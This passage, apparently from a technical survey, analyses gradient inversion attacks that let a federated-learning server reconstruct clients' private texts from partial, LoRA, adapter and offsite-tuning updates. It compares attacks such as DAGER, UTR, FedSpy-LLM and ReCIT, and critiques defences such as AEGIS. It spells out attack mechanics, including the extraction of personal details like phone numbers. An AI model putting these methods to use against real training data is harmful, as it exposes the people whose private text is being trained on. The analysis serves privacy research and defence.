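Shrikanth and colleagues report that *DAGER*, FILM and *SOMP* recovered no sentence exactly in any setting, even with 256 tokens on GPT-J-6B, a sixteenth of the model's width. This is surprising, since Petrov and colleagues reported ROUGE scores above 99 for batches at a much larger fraction of the limit.

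The appendix explains much of the conflict. Petrov and colleagues mostly tested classification, while Shrikanth and colleagues tested next-token prediction. On that task, *DAGER* misses the last token of every sentence, so it scores zero on exact recovery however small the batch. A missing full stop barely changes the ROUGE score, and common implementations ignore punctuation altogether. The new attack can find the last token because that token was a prediction target and so affects the output table. This is an advantage, but a small one for an attacker who already has the rest of the sentence.

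The settings also differed. Shrikanth and colleagues left out the workaround that caps the span at $d - 20$ dimensions, though they report that adding it in some failed cases produced no candidates. They stopped any search that reached 10 million extensions, counted it as a failure and discarded its partial results. On Pythia and GPT-J, the first stage yields one word list for the whole batch, so 32 texts of eight tokens need at most about $32 \times 256 \times 8 \approx 65{,}000$ extensions, while 1,024 texts of 16 tokens could need 268 million. The 10-million limit therefore matters for large batches but shouldn't affect small ones, as long as the second-layer check rejects false continuations.

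Shrikanth and colleagues put FILM at a disadvantage by running it on pretrained models that had not begun to memorise the clients' texts. They had no original code for *SOMP*, so they wrote their own version. The published ROUGE-2 of 94.5 for *SOMP* on eight short sentences with GPT-J-6B would be hard to reach without many exact recoveries, so either their version or the change of training task probably lowered its results.

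The missing last token does not fully explain the new attack's lead over *DAGER*. Shrikanth and colleagues also measured partial overlap, which gives credit for incomplete sentences, and their attack still scored higher in almost all settings. But in the *TIGER* experiments, which also used next-token prediction but left the last token out of the scoring, *DAGER* recovered most of the text in small batches. Above the token limit, the new attack's lead is credible because the span check gives no information there. Below it, a fairer comparison would run the public *DAGER* code on a model it supports, such as GPT-2 or LLaMA-2 7B, and ignore the last token.

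## Uploading only part of the gradient

Clients often send the server much less than the full gradient, mainly to save bandwidth and memory. Jiang and colleagues describe several ways of doing this. With BitFit, clients train only the bias terms. With FeS, they train only the biases of the middle layers and freeze the weights of the lower ones. FedCyBGD splits the model into blocks, and each client updates one or a few of them in turn. Any privacy these methods provide is a side effect, but it seems reasonable to expect some, since an attacker who sees 1% of the gradient ought to learn less than one who sees all of it.

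### Matching a single component

Li, Xu and Dras tested this expectation in *Seeing the Forest through the Trees* (2024) by adapting LAMP, the gradient-matching attack. LAMP compares the gradient of a dummy text $x'$ with the client's across the whole model, while the adapted attack compares only the set $S$ of parts that the client sent:

$$\min_{x'} \sum_{i \in S} \text{dist}\big(g_i(x'),\, g_i\big)$$

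The attacker knows all the weights, so it can still run the dummy text through the whole model, compute every gradient, and ignore those that were not uploaded. The smallest part of the gradient that leaked text came from a single linear component with 0.54% of the model's parameters.

The counting argument helps explain why a small part of the gradient can be enough to recover the text. The gradient of one query matrix in BERT has 589,824 entries. Four film review phrases of ten tokens each have 40 × 768 = 30,720 input coordinates, so this one gradient gives the attacker about 19 times as many equations as unknowns.

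Zhang and colleagues present the partial-gradient attack as one of their own experiments, but their ROUGE-L scores match those of Li, Xu and Dras to the decimal. They are best read as one set of results, not two. The scores are averages over ten batches on BERT:

| Gradients the attacker sees | Share of parameters | SST-2, 1 sentence | SST-2, 4 sentences | CoLA, 4 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
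| Whole model | 100% | 85.6 | 59.5 | 43.8 |
| All transformer layers | 78% | 87.1 | 57.7 | 46.5 |
| First layer | 6.5% | 82.1 | 42.2 | 38.9 |
| First layer, query matrix | 0.5% | 79.7 | 40.1 | 35.9 |
| First layer, attention output matrix | 0.5% | 73.9 | 47.5 | 33.9 |
| First layer, first feed-forward matrix | 2.2% | 66.9 | 39.0 | 35.0 |
| First layer, second feed-forward matrix | 2.2% | 80.6 | 45.9 | 35.2 |

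With a batch of four SST-2 sentences, an attacker who saw only the attention output matrix scored 80% as high as one who saw the whole gradient. Withholding the other 99.5% of the gradient therefore protected the client less than increasing the batch from one sentence to four.

Small differences in the table mean little. The attention output matrix scored higher than the complete first layer, which contains it. Since extra information cannot in principle make a text harder to recover, the gap must come from the small sample or from the optimiser getting stuck. On four of the longer Rotten Tomatoes reviews, every upload scored between 17.7 and 20.2, but the whole gradient scored only 19.0, so withholding part of it could not lower the score much. The experiment shows that partial uploads leak about as much as full ones where LAMP works. It is weak evidence about decoders such as GPT-2, on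 which LAMP fails at small batch sizes even with the full gradient.

### Which part the client sends

For decoders, the more relevant attack is *DAGER*, which needs gradients from only the first two attention layers, so the share of the gradient that a client uploads is a poor guide to its risk. In the smallest GPT-2, the two query matrices that the attack uses hold 1.2 million parameters, about 1% of the model, and a client that uploads only their gradients exposes its batch to near-exact recovery. Uploading the gradients of the last ten of the twelve layers covers 57% of the model but leaves out everything that the published attack uses.

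Withholding only the query gradients would not help. The key and value matrices receive the same token vectors, so the attacker can run the span check on their gradients instead.

Training block by block spreads the risk unevenly. Suppose three clinics divide GPT-2's twelve layers into blocks of four. Only the clinic with the first block uploads what *DAGER* needs. If the blocks rotate, each clinic is exposed every third round. The two rounds in between would not protect clinics that train on the same letters every round.

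Bias-only training removes far more of the gradient. A layer adds the same bias to every token's output, so the bias gradient is the sum of the output gradients of all tokens. It contains no token vectors for the span check to test and no rows that correspond to words. GPT-2 has 102,144 bias terms, 0.08% of its parameters. Above 133 tokens, the input has more unknown coordinates than the model has bias terms, and the non-uniqueness theorem of Zhang and colleagues applies, though only to continuous inputs. An attacker could still try gradient matching on short texts, but it is unclear how well that would work. Many clients also cannot use bias-only training, because LLaMA models have no bias terms.

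### Uploads from later layers

There is little direct evidence on clients that upload only later layers. Li, Xu and Dras report leakage from various intermediate layers, but all the scores in the table above are for the first layer or for larger parts of the model that include it.

*DAGER* in its basic form needs the first two layers, but in principle the span check also works on later ones. The query gradient of layer 9 contains the vectors that entered layer 9, and in a decoder the vector for the opening token depends on that token alone. The attacker could run all 50,257 possible opening tokens of GPT-2 through the first eight layers, keep those that pass the check, and then try all 50,257 continuations of each. For eight sentences of 20 tokens, this takes about 8 million checks, compared with 1,280 with word lists from the first layer. Each check also takes more computation, since the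 candidate has to go through eight layers instead of one. The total is still far less than an exhaustive search over whole sentences would need.

It is uncertain whether this would work in practice. Rounding errors build up from layer to layer, and the span check is sensitive to them. Petrov and colleagues already allowed a distance 100 times as large in the second layer as in the first. The results in *TIGER* are somewhat encouraging for an attacker, because reconstructions improved as the attacker added deeper layers, but the attack always used the early layers too.

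The training task also affects how much a partial upload reveals. When a client fine-tunes GPT-2 for classification, the classifier uses only the final token's vector. The other tokens' queries in the last layer therefore don't affect the loss, and that layer's query gradient contains only one vector per text. Because this vector depends on every token, the attacker would have to guess the whole text before testing the guess. The key and value gradients of the same layer still contain the other tokens' vectors, so a client would have to withhold those gradients too.

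The output table, at the end of the model, leaks more directly. In next-token training, the row for a word that actually came next usually changes much more than the row for a word that the model merely considered possible. *AEGIS* (2026), which proposes a defence against gradient inversion, includes an attack that uses only the size of each row's change. On GPT-2 and its largest version, GPT-2 XL, the attack scored between 47 and 64 on ROUGE-1. A client that trained only the output table could therefore still reveal about half of its words, though not their order.

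### Sparse gradients

Instead of leaving out whole layers, a client can send only the largest entries of the gradient and set the rest to zero. Zhu and colleagues considered this kind of pruning the most effective defence that leaves the training settings unchanged. They were thinking of gradient matching. Pruning also interferes with the span check, as the earlier three-dimensional example shows. The client's gradient there had rank 2. If the client deletes every entry of size 1, it sends

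$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 2 \\ 2 & 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

which has rank 3. Its columns span the whole space, so every candidate token passes, including false ones.

Gupta and colleagues found that pruning does little to hide the words revealed by the embedding table's gradient. The client has to tell the server the position of each remaining entry, and the row number in this table identifies the word.

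Pruning gave partial and erratic protection in the tests in *AEGIS*. Against GPT-2, the attack still scored between 55 and 81 on ROUGE-1 with half of the gradient entries deleted, and above 39 with 99% deleted. In one test on LLaMA-2 7B, deleting 99% lowered the score to 11. The attack in these tests is a version of *DAGER* that falls back on the embedding table when the attention gradients are unusable, which probably explains much of its remaining success. Combining pruning with a frozen embedding table might protect a client better, but *AEGIS* does not report that combination.

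### Masking the parts that leak

*AEGIS* takes the most systematic approach to partial uploads by removing or masking each part known to leak. The client

1. freezes all attention matrices, so that they have no gradient to send;
2. adds random noise to every row of the embedding gradient, so that the rows of absent words are no longer zero;
3. adds noise to the feed-forward gradients, whose columns also carry information about the tokens.

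The developers tested the defence on 11 models, from BERT with 110 million parameters to LLaMA-2 13B, with batches of eight texts from six collections. Without it, *DAGER* scored close to 100 on most of the models. With it, the attacker recovered almost nothing. The paper's introduction and discussion of the results give a ROUGE-1 of at most 0.5, but the detailed results list scores between 2 and 9.

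In tests on GPT-2, neither measure was enough by itself. Freezing attention left ROUGE-1 at 50.9, the same score an attacker gets from the embedding table's gradient alone. Adding noise only to the embedding table's gradient left it at 100, because the span check does not need that gradient. Combining the two measures reduced it to 2.7.

One other result from this comparison is hard to explain. Adding noise to the embedding and feed-forward gradients, with attention left trainable, lowered the score to 3.3. The upload still included the attention gradients, though, which are all *DAGER* needs. The masking code may have accidentally altered these gradients. If so, part of the measured protection came from a step that the paper does not describe.

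The developers also tested the defence against an attacker who knows about it and, finding no attention gradients, runs the span check on the first feed-forward matrix. On GPT-2 XL, this attacker scored a ROUGE-1 of 29.2 when the defence froze attention and masked the embedding table, and adding the third step cut the score to 3.6. On the smallest GPT-2, the score was 26.5 with or without the third step.

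This attack was probably weaker than it could have been. In GPT-2, the feed-forward step receives vectors that contain information from earlier tokens, so plain vocabulary vectors fit its gradient poorly. Even with no defence, the attack scored only 36.2 on the smallest GPT-2. A better attacker would run candidate beginnings of the text through the first attention layer, whose weights the server knows, and test the results, much as *DAGER* does in its second stage.

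In the tests above, the client kept 30% of the true feed-forward gradient under the noise. In later tests, it kept none, and the adaptive attacks scored only 2 or 3. No attacker could do much better against that part of the upload, since it is pure noise.

The client trains on the same masked gradient that it sends, so masking also hinders training. In the embedding table, the client keeps 30% of the true gradient, but for a model of GPT-2's width, the noise in a typical row is about 92 times as large as the gradient that remains. According to the paper's overview, the second feed-forward matrix and the normalisation layers keep the model useful, but the implementation masks these too. At the strongest setting, the model can learn very little from the client's text.

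The reported loss in model quality is nevertheless close to zero. With the defence, GPT-2's perplexity on test text went from 26.0 to 25.6, and its accuracy stayed at 38%. GPT-2 XL's perplexity fell from 25.7 to 22.1, and its accuracy rose from 38% to 41%. Most of that gain also appeared when the client only froze attention, which suggests that the undefended model had overfitted. According to the paper, perplexity did not rise on any model, but its training curves show a rise of about 8% on LLaMA-2 13B.

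These figures would be more convincing if the comparison of the defence's components included the pretrained models' scores before fine-tuning. If GPT-2 did about as well without fine-tuning, the defence would have preserved a model that the clients had hardly changed. The perplexities reported alongside the adaptive attack also come from the version that kept 30% of the feed-forward gradient, so they do not show how much the strongest setting harms performance. The defence adds a modest amount of computation, making each training step 10% to 22% longer, and shrinks the upload by 23% to 32% because it leaves out the attention gradients.

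The defence did not stop GRAB, the attack from *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training*. Like the adapted LAMP, GRAB searches for a text whose gradient matches the client's, so it can use whatever signal remains. With the defence, its ROUGE-1 fell from 66.0 to 28.3 on Rotten Tomatoes, but only from 53.3 to 46.3 on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. On a set of dialogues, it rose from 38.8 to 52.6. Each average covers only three to five sentences, so the rise is probably due to chance, but the results give no reason to think that the defence reliably blocks this kind of attack.

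All of these tests used a single upload from a single client. The noise protects the text less over many rounds, because the client adds new noise each time while the text may stay the same. If a clinic trained on the same letters for 100 rounds and the model changed slowly, an attacker who averaged the uploads would reduce the noise by a factor of ten and keep the signal. In the embedding table, the noise would then be about nine times as large as the signal instead of 92 times. The developers list this kind of averaging among the attacks they did not test.

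## LoRA and adapter updates

A client that uploads only GPT-2's first query gradient sends it intact, so the span check still works. With LoRA, the client instead sends two compressed versions of that gradient, and whether they hide the text depends mainly on how the number of tokens compares with the rank $r$.

### The gradients of the two LoRA matrices

With LoRA, a layer with the frozen weight matrix $W$ computes, for a token vector $z$ of width $d$,

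$$q = zW + zAB$$

where $A$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $B$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns. (Many papers write vectors as columns, which turns the same computation into $Wx + BAx$.) The client trains only $A$ and $B$.

The added path consists of two linear layers in a row. The first turns $z$ into $zA$, a list of only $r$ numbers, and the second multiplies that list by $B$. The gradient of a linear layer is the transposed inputs times the output gradients. For $B$, the inputs are the rows of $ZA$ and the output gradients are $\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial Q$. For $A$, the inputs are the token vectors $Z$, and by the chain rule the output gradients are $(\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial Q)\,B^\top$. This gives

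$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A} = Z^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial Q}\, B^\top, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial B} = A^\top Z^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial Q}$$

Under full fine-tuning, the client would send $G = Z^\top\, \partial \mathcal{L}/\partial Q$. With LoRA, it sends $GB^\top$ and $A^\top G$ instead. The server sent out $A$ and $B$ at the start of the round, so it knows exactly how the client compressed $G$. For one query matrix of LLaMA-2 7B at rank 16, the two gradients contain 131,072 numbers, 0.8% of the 16.8 million in $G$.

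### Twenty tokens at rank 16

Each column of the gradient of $A$ is still a weighted sum of the client's token vectors, but there are only $r$ columns, so the gradient's rank is at most $r$. A plain span check on this gradient therefore handles about $r$ tokens instead of $d$. For LLaMA-2 7B at rank 16, the limit drops from 4,096 tokens to 16.

LoRA also changes how the check fails. In full fine-tuning, when a batch exceeds $d$ tokens, the gradient's columns span the whole space and every candidate passes. Under LoRA, when a batch exceeds $r$ tokens, the columns span only part of the space spanned by the true tokens. The true token vectors are not fully contained in that part, so they fail along with the false ones.

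The earlier example in three dimensions shows this at rank 1. If $B = (1,0,0)$, the gradient of $A$ is the first column of the full gradient, $(1,1,2)$. This leaves the same line as when the attacker discarded a direction by mistake, so both true tokens again fail, each at a distance of 0.71 from the line. They are still closer than the false token $(1,1,0)$, which lies 1.155 away.

If a clinic trains LLaMA-2 7B at rank 16 on one sentence with 20 different tokens, the token vectors span 20 dimensions, and the gradient of $A$ covers at most 16 of them. As a rough estimate, if the token vectors are perpendicular and the 16 dimensions are a random choice among the 20, a true token's vector keeps 16/20 of its squared length when projected. Its distance from the projection is therefore $\sqrt{0.2}$, or 45% of its length, compared with 99.8% for a false token. The strict threshold in *DAGER* would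 reject both, but an attacker who ranked the candidates by distance could still separate them. With 400 tokens, the distances would be 98% and 99.8%, which would make the candidates hard to rank. Real token vectors share common directions, so the actual gap is probably smaller.

An attacker can also raise the limit by combining matrices. If the client adapts both the query and the value matrix of the first layer, each has its own $A$, and the two gradients together supply up to 32 columns from the same 20-dimensional span. The plain check then works again, provided that 20 of them are independent. Repeated rounds could also help. LoRA leaves the embedding table frozen, so the same sentence produces the same first-layer vectors every time, and each round adds columns. But if $B$ changes slowly, the new columns will nearly repeat the old ones, and rounding errors may be larger than the difference.

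These options follow from the algebra, but how well they work in practice is an open question. They suggest that rank 16 protects less than the figure of 16 tokens implies. By the counting argument, even rank 8 with two adapted matrices per layer gives the attacker more numbers than unknowns for up to 1,024 tokens in LLaMA-2 7B.

### The first training step

LoRA training usually starts with $B$ set to zero, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the pretrained one. The gradient of $A$ is then $GB^\top = 0$, so a client that sends a gradient after its first step reveals nothing through $A$.

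The gradient of $B$ is not zero, because $A$ starts with random values. Its columns are weighted sums of the compressed token vectors $zA$, so an attacker can compress every vector in the vocabulary with the known $A$ and run the span check in $r$ dimensions. In principle this works as long as the batch has fewer than $r$ independent tokens. For a 20-token sentence at rank 16, the compressed vectors span all 16 dimensions, so every word in the vocabulary passes the check on $B$, while the check on $A$ returns no words.

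Petrov and colleagues avoided the early steps. Since the zeros in $B$ also lower the rank of the gradient of $A$ during the next few steps, they first trained LLaMA-3.1 8B for three epochs on film reviews, at rank 256. They then attacked a batch of four reviews and scored 94.8 on ROUGE-1 and 94.2 on ROUGE-2. (The caption of the results gives a default batch of 16, but the detailed description of this test says four.)

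Four such reviews come to roughly 84 words, or perhaps 100 tokens, well below 256. The test therefore confirms that the check works on $A$ when there are fewer tokens than the rank, but it gives no evidence about ranks of 8 or 16, which a single review would exceed. At rank 256, the two thin matrices together have an eighth as many parameters as the matrix they adapt. Petrov and colleagues call this rank standard for LLaMA-2, though the other attacks on LoRA text models below were tested at ranks of 32 and 64.

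### Adapters next to the embedding table

*Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* reports much larger recoveries with an attack called UTR. The attack targets bottleneck adapters and, according to the paper, would not directly apply to other kinds of PEFT, so its results provide little evidence about LoRA.

A bottleneck adapter shrinks each vector from $d$ numbers to a smaller number $m$, applies an activation function such as ReLU, and expands the result back to $d$. UTR needs one adapter directly after the frozen embedding table and another after the first transformer layer. The adapter framework MAD-X places adapters after the embedding table. A client that uses adapters only inside the transformer layers would not give the attacker the gradient of the first adapter UTR needs.

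The attack has two stages:

1. **Listing the words.** Each of the $m$ units in the shrinking layer has a weight gradient and a bias gradient. Dividing one by the other gives a mixture of the token vectors that activated the unit. The attacker looks up every vocabulary entry in the frozen embedding table and keeps those whose vectors lie in the span of the $m$ mixtures. (The paper's abstract attributes this step to attention patterns, but the method itself uses the embedding table.)
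2. **Building sentences.** The attacker extends partial sentences one word at a time, computes the vector that each would feed to the second adapter, and checks it against that adapter's gradient. Filters discard immediate repetitions, violations of more than 50 grammar rules, and sentences that a separate language model finds incoherent.

The first stage is DAGER's span check with a limit of $m$ independent tokens. In the main tests, $m$ was half the model's width, or 640 for GPT-2 Large, which is 40 times a LoRA rank of 16.

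UTR scored at least 99 on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 for batches of up to eight texts on BERT, GPT-2 Large and Qwen2.5-7B. With film reviews, it scored 100 on Qwen even for a batch of 128, but on GPT-2 Large it fell from 100 for a batch of 32 to zero for 64. GPT-2's one-way attention is unlikely to have caused this collapse, although the UTR paper suggests it did. Qwen2.5 also uses one-way attention, but the paper lists it as bidirectional.

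The bottleneck is a better explanation for the collapse. The reviews average 21 words, so a batch of 32 contains about 670 words and a batch of 64 about 1,340. After allowing for repeated words, the batch of 32 probably fits within 640 independent vectors and the batch of 64 probably does not. A batch of 128 short CoLA sentences, with about 990 words and many repeats, still gave a perfect score.

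The second stage is harder to reconcile with the limit. Repeated words no longer share a vector after the first transformer layer, so those 990 words produce far more than 640 independent vectors. Many true sentences should then fail the check, but they may have passed because of the chosen tolerance. With a loose tolerance, UTR stayed near-perfect as batches grew, and with a strict one it collapsed, as one would expect if the true vectors lay slightly outside the span. A loose tolerance also lets in more false sentences, leaving more for the language filters to remove. Such filters suit ordinary English prose better than clinical shorthand or CoLA, which contains deliberately ungrammatical sentences.

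The scores are also less informative about real deployments because the experiments kept only the first two transformer layers of each model. The full models did not fit in 24 GB of graphics memory, so "Qwen2.5-7B" means a two-layer piece of that model. The linear-layer identity holds at any depth, so a full model should leak in the same way, but the experiments did not check this. The comparison with older attacks is also weak. The scores for LAMP match, to the decimal, those published for full fine-tuning, so they do not show how well LAMP works with adapter gradients. For DAGER, the paper used its own version on the grounds that the original was not open source, although Petrov and colleagues had released their code.

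The adapter's design affects the risk. UTR recovered less as the bottleneck shrank from the full width to an eighth. Replacing ReLU with GELU, a smoother activation function, lowered recovery by about 15%. Adapters three layers deep lowered it by about 10% for batches below 64 and by about 80% for larger ones. The attacker still recovered about 65% of the text after the smallest 90% of gradient entries were deleted, and about 25% after 99% were deleted.

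### Searching inside the low-rank subspace

Meerza, Wang and Liu (2026), in *FedSpy-LLM*, attack LoRA as well as much narrower adapters. The server in their threat model is honest but curious, sees each client's gradient separately and gets no gradient for the embedding table. Their method returns to gradient matching, with two added penalties that keep the dummy input $x$ near the subspace that the gradient reveals:

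$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \gamma\, \| x - \text{proj}(x) \| + \eta\, \| P_{\mathcal{N}}\, x \|^2$$

The first term measures the mismatch between the gradients. The second is the distance used in the span check. The third penalises the part of $x$ that lies in the null space, which the paper describes as the $d - r$ directions outside the gradient's column span. The weights $\gamma$ and $\eta$ set the strength of the penalties.

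As described, the two penalties measure the same thing, since the part of $x$ outside the span is $x - \text{proj}(x)$. The third term therefore increases the weight of the second without adding information about the text.

The paper also justifies the penalties with a theorem that the token vectors lie in the gradient's column span whenever the gradient is rank-deficient. Under the usual full-rank condition, this is true when the rank is low because the batch has few tokens. But when the rank is low because $r$ is small, most true vectors lie outside the span, as in the 20-token example, and the penalties pull the search away from them. The penalties may still help, because true tokens remain closer to the span than most false ones.

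Once the attacker has the tokens, it puts them in order. The attacker tries each token in the next position, computes the gradient of the partial sentence, and keeps the token whose gradient is closest in direction to the client's.

Meerza and colleagues tested batches of four texts with SLoRA, a federated variant of LoRA, at rank 32, and with FedAdapter, at a bottleneck of 32. They ran DAGER on the same updates. The ROUGE-1 scores were:

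| Model and texts | Approximate size of the batch | Attack | Full gradient | SLoRA | FedAdapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, CoLA | 31 words | DAGER | 100 | 58.2 | 45.3 |
| | | FedSpy-LLM | 94.3 | 61.9 | 45.7 |
| GPT-2, film reviews | 84 words | DAGER | 97.2 | 58.3 | 43.7 |
| | | FedSpy-LLM | 91.2 | 73.1 | 54.7 |
| GPT-2, clinical notes | up to 1,024 tokens | DAGER | 90.2 | 54.1 | 43.1 |
| | | FedSpy-LLM | 88.1 | 66.1 | 54.1 |
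| LLaMA-2 7B, CoLA | 31 words | DAGER | 100 | 48.7 | 38.1 |
| | | FedSpy-LLM | 96.6 | 55.7 | 41.1 |

Compressing the update lowered both attacks' scores by between a fifth and two-thirds, but the remaining leak is still serious. On clinical notes, FedSpy-LLM recovered about two-thirds of the words from SLoRA updates, many of them in the right order (ROUGE-2 of 62.7). LAMP, an ordinary gradient-matching attack, did far worse, scoring 13.6 on CoLA sentences under SLoRA.

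### Scores that do not follow the token limit

DAGER's scores in this table are hard to explain. At rank 32, four CoLA sentences roughly reach the limit, four film reviews are almost three times over it, and four clinical notes could be 32 times over it. The check should fail almost completely on the notes, yet DAGER's score under SLoRA fell only from 58.2 to 54.1.

SLoRA's design may partly explain why its scores are insensitive to length. It combines standard federated training with a matrix decomposition that gives the thin matrices a better starting point than zeros. Meerza and colleagues attacked a randomly chosen round. If some of the chosen rounds fell in the initial phase, before the client switched to low-rank updates, the average would mix nearly complete recoveries with failures. The starting point would also keep the gradient of $A$ from vanishing. This explanation does not cover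 FedAdapter, where the scores are just as insensitive to length.

The full-gradient results look unusual too. On GPT-2, the paper's version of DAGER scored 71.2 on 16 clinical notes, which could contain up to 4,096 tokens, more than five times the model's width. In the original tests, DAGER scored 2.8 on 64 short reviews with far fewer tokens. Either most of the notes were much shorter than the 256-token cap or the two versions of the attack behave differently. The paper's tables also likely contain a mistake, since the FedSpy-LLM scores in one table for batches of 32 and 64 CoLA sentences on GPT-2 are the same as the DAGER scores in another.

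The comparison between the two attacks is therefore more useful than their absolute scores. With LoRA at rank 32, a guided search usually beats a strict check, by 4 to 15 points on GPT-2. The guided search is slow, taking nine hours on GPT-2 and 14 hours on LLaMA-2 7B for the clinical notes, with A100 GPUs.

### Filling the gap with outside knowledge

When the update no longer determines the text, an attacker can use knowledge about what the data probably look like. Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, studied this for images, with a vision transformer that clients fine-tuned through LoRA. Starting from different random points, gradient matching converged on different images whose gradients were almost identical. Many had the right patches in the wrong places, because the position vectors were frozen and the update did not show where each patch belonged.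 Restricting the search to images from a generator trained on similar pictures helped but did not make the answer unique.

To remedy this, they had the server prescribe a model with trainable position vectors in every layer after the first. This improved reconstruction quality on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, by about 10 decibels, or roughly a tenfold drop in squared error. The main tests used one image per batch. The server follows the protocol and announces the architecture openly, but it chooses that architecture to help the attack, so it is more powerful than a server that only reads updates. Other attacks go further and alter the weights that clients download, as PEFTLeak does with adapters and Sami and colleagues do with LoRA.

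For text, the corresponding prior knowledge is how people write and what personal details appear in their messages. ReCIT, a 2025 attack, tries to recover such details, including names and phone numbers. The attacker first fine-tunes the pretrained model to memorise personal information more readily, which puts the attack outside the honest-but-curious setting. Zhang and colleagues reran ReCIT on Enron emails with LoRA and with FedAdapter. At a LoRA rank of 64, it reportedly extracted 48.27% of its targets at batch size 2 and 29.42% at batch size 128.

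That is a mild decline for a batch 64 times as large. A plain span check at rank 64 would fail on as few as two emails of ordinary length. ReCIT's rate can't be compared with the ROUGE scores above because it counts only personal details. The choice of emails may also make the attack look stronger than it is. The Enron collection has been public for over two decades, so a pretrained model may have seen parts of it, and some of the extracted details could come from the model's memory instead of the client's update. A test on private emails written after the model's training would separate these two sources.

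## Proxy models and models the attacker does not know

With LoRA and adapters, the client still holds the whole model and the server knows its weights. Two other arrangements differ from this, and the word "proxy" can refer to either. In the first, clients train a smaller or compressed stand-in for the full model and upload its updates. This hides the provider's model from the clients but hides nothing from the server. In the second, the attacker does not know the client's current weights and must use a copy that may differ from them, which makes the attack considerably harder.

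### Offsite-tuning

*Offsite-Tuning* (Xiao, Lin and Han, 2023) presents a scheme for a provider that will not release its model and a client that will not release its data.

1. The provider sends the client the first two and last two transformer layers intact. Xiao and colleagues call these four layers the adapter, although they are ordinary layers and not the small bottleneck modules of the same name.
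2. The provider compresses the layers in between into an emulator. It drops layers at regular intervals and, if it can afford to, trains the rest to imitate the original.
3. The client trains the four layers on its own texts, with the frozen emulator between them, and sends them back.
4. The provider puts the trained layers around its original middle layers.

GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, and the emulator replaces the middle 44 with 16. Fine-tuning with the emulator lowered the full model's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 20.4 to 14.9, compared with 13.6 for ordinary fine-tuning. The client's compressed version reached only 17.6. The gap between the compressed and full models is intentional, because it gives clients a reason to keep using the provider's model.

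The client's text has no comparable protection, except that it stays on the client's machine. Xiao and colleagues acknowledged that they had not fully shown that the method leaks no data, and called for research on reconstructing data from the adapter and emulator.

The linear-layer identity explains why the emulator does not hinder the attacker. The token vectors in the first query gradient depend only on the parts of the model before the first attention layer, which the provider sent out unchanged. The emulator comes later, so it affects only the output gradients, which the span check does not need. The vectors in the second layer's gradient also depend on the first layer, which the provider also knows. The client therefore uploads exactly the two layers that *DAGER* needs. Gradient matching does require the emulator, because the attacker has to compute complete trial gradients, but the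 provider built it and has a copy.

### Extracting personal details under offsite-tuning

Xie, He and colleagues (2025), in *ReCIT*, tested two attacks on this kind of upload, ReCIT itself and *DAGER*. They used Bloomz-3B, an open multilingual model with a width of 2,560. The table shows the percentage of personal details that each attack extracted from batches of Enron emails:

| Training | Attack | Batch of 2 | Batch of 16 | Batch of 128 |
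|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | DAGER | 49.96 | 24.75 | 10.53 |
| Full fine-tuning | ReCIT | 54.53 | 41.21 | 30.07 |
| Offsite-tuning | DAGER | 48.56 | 24.89 | 10.18 |
| Offsite-tuning | ReCIT | 51.74 | 40.84 | 28.43 |

Offsite-tuning made almost no difference to either attack. On batches of two, *DAGER* did almost as well as ReCIT, although only ReCIT tampers with the model first. An honest-but-curious server could therefore extract nearly as much from small batches as a server that tampers with the model. On batches of 128, *DAGER* recovered about a third as much as ReCIT.

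Xie and colleagues, however, set the emulator's size to the model's total number of layers minus four, which apparently means that they dropped no layers and tested the upload of four layers from an otherwise complete model. By the linear-layer identity, dropping middle layers should not protect the client against *DAGER*. It might matter more for ReCIT, whose last step prompts the trained model to complete a phrase such as "Juliana's phone number is". Four layers trained with a compressed emulator might reproduce the number less reliably once the provider moves them into the full model. But the provider could also prompt the compressed model, which is the one the client trained.

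The secrets in this test were numbers in synthetic messages that GPT-4o wrote and the experimenters mixed in with the emails, which largely removes the concern that the model had already memorised them from public copies of the Enron collection. Zhang and colleagues report the same extraction rates to the decimal for LoRA, FedAdapter and offsite-tuning, so their ReCIT results are not an independent replication. They also measured task accuracy. For batches of 128 emails, offsite-tuning lowered accuracy by 1.5 points and ReCIT's extraction rate by 1.6 points compared with full fine-tuning.

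*DAGER*'s success rate of about 50% on batches of two is surprisingly low, since Petrov and colleagues recovered much larger batches almost word for word. Xie and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it recovered the personal detail correctly, but that alone should not halve the rate. A better-tuned span check might recover more.

### Stand-ins that upload only the last layers

FedOT, the federated version of offsite-tuning, also trains the first two and last two layers, so its uploads expose the same gradients. *FedBiOT* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) changes this design in ways that make inversion harder, although it was designed to save computation and bandwidth. Clients train only the last two or four layers of a compressed LLaMA-2 7B, using LoRA at rank 8. Between rounds, the server adjusts the emulator on a public dataset to keep it imitating the full model.

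The change did not hurt accuracy on school mathematics problems. With a fifth of the middle layers dropped, the full model solved 15.2% of the problems with FedBiOT's two trained layers and 10.2% with FedOT's. The original model, prompted with worked examples, solved 13.4%.

To attack FedBiOT, the server would have to run candidate beginnings of a text through the emulator and test the resulting vectors against the update for the last layers. The full model would give slightly different vectors, but the server has both models. Compression would reduce the computation needed for the search. If the server dropped half of the 30 frozen layers, each candidate would pass through only 15.

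The main obstacles are LoRA and the training schedule. Two adapted layers, with about 131,000 trainable parameters each, give the attacker about 262,000 numbers. By the counting argument, the input coordinates outnumber these above 64 tokens. In the experiments, each client took 30 steps of 10 texts each before uploading, so even at an average of 50 tokens per text, one upload would cover 15,000 tokens. The counting theorem does not rule out recovering discrete tokens, but no attack described so far comes close to working at rank 8 with that many tokens. A client that sent a full gradient for the same layers after every step would lose most of this protection, although it would still be training a proxy model.

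### Proxy-tuning

Proxy-tuning leaves the large model untouched. *CPT* (2024), which proposes a variant, describes the basic method. Someone fine-tunes a small model and, when generating text, adds the change in its output to the large model's output. The outputs are logits, the scores that a model gives each possible next token before turning them into probabilities:

$$s(v) = s_{\text{large}}(v) + s_{\text{tuned}}(v) - s_{\text{untuned}}(v)$$

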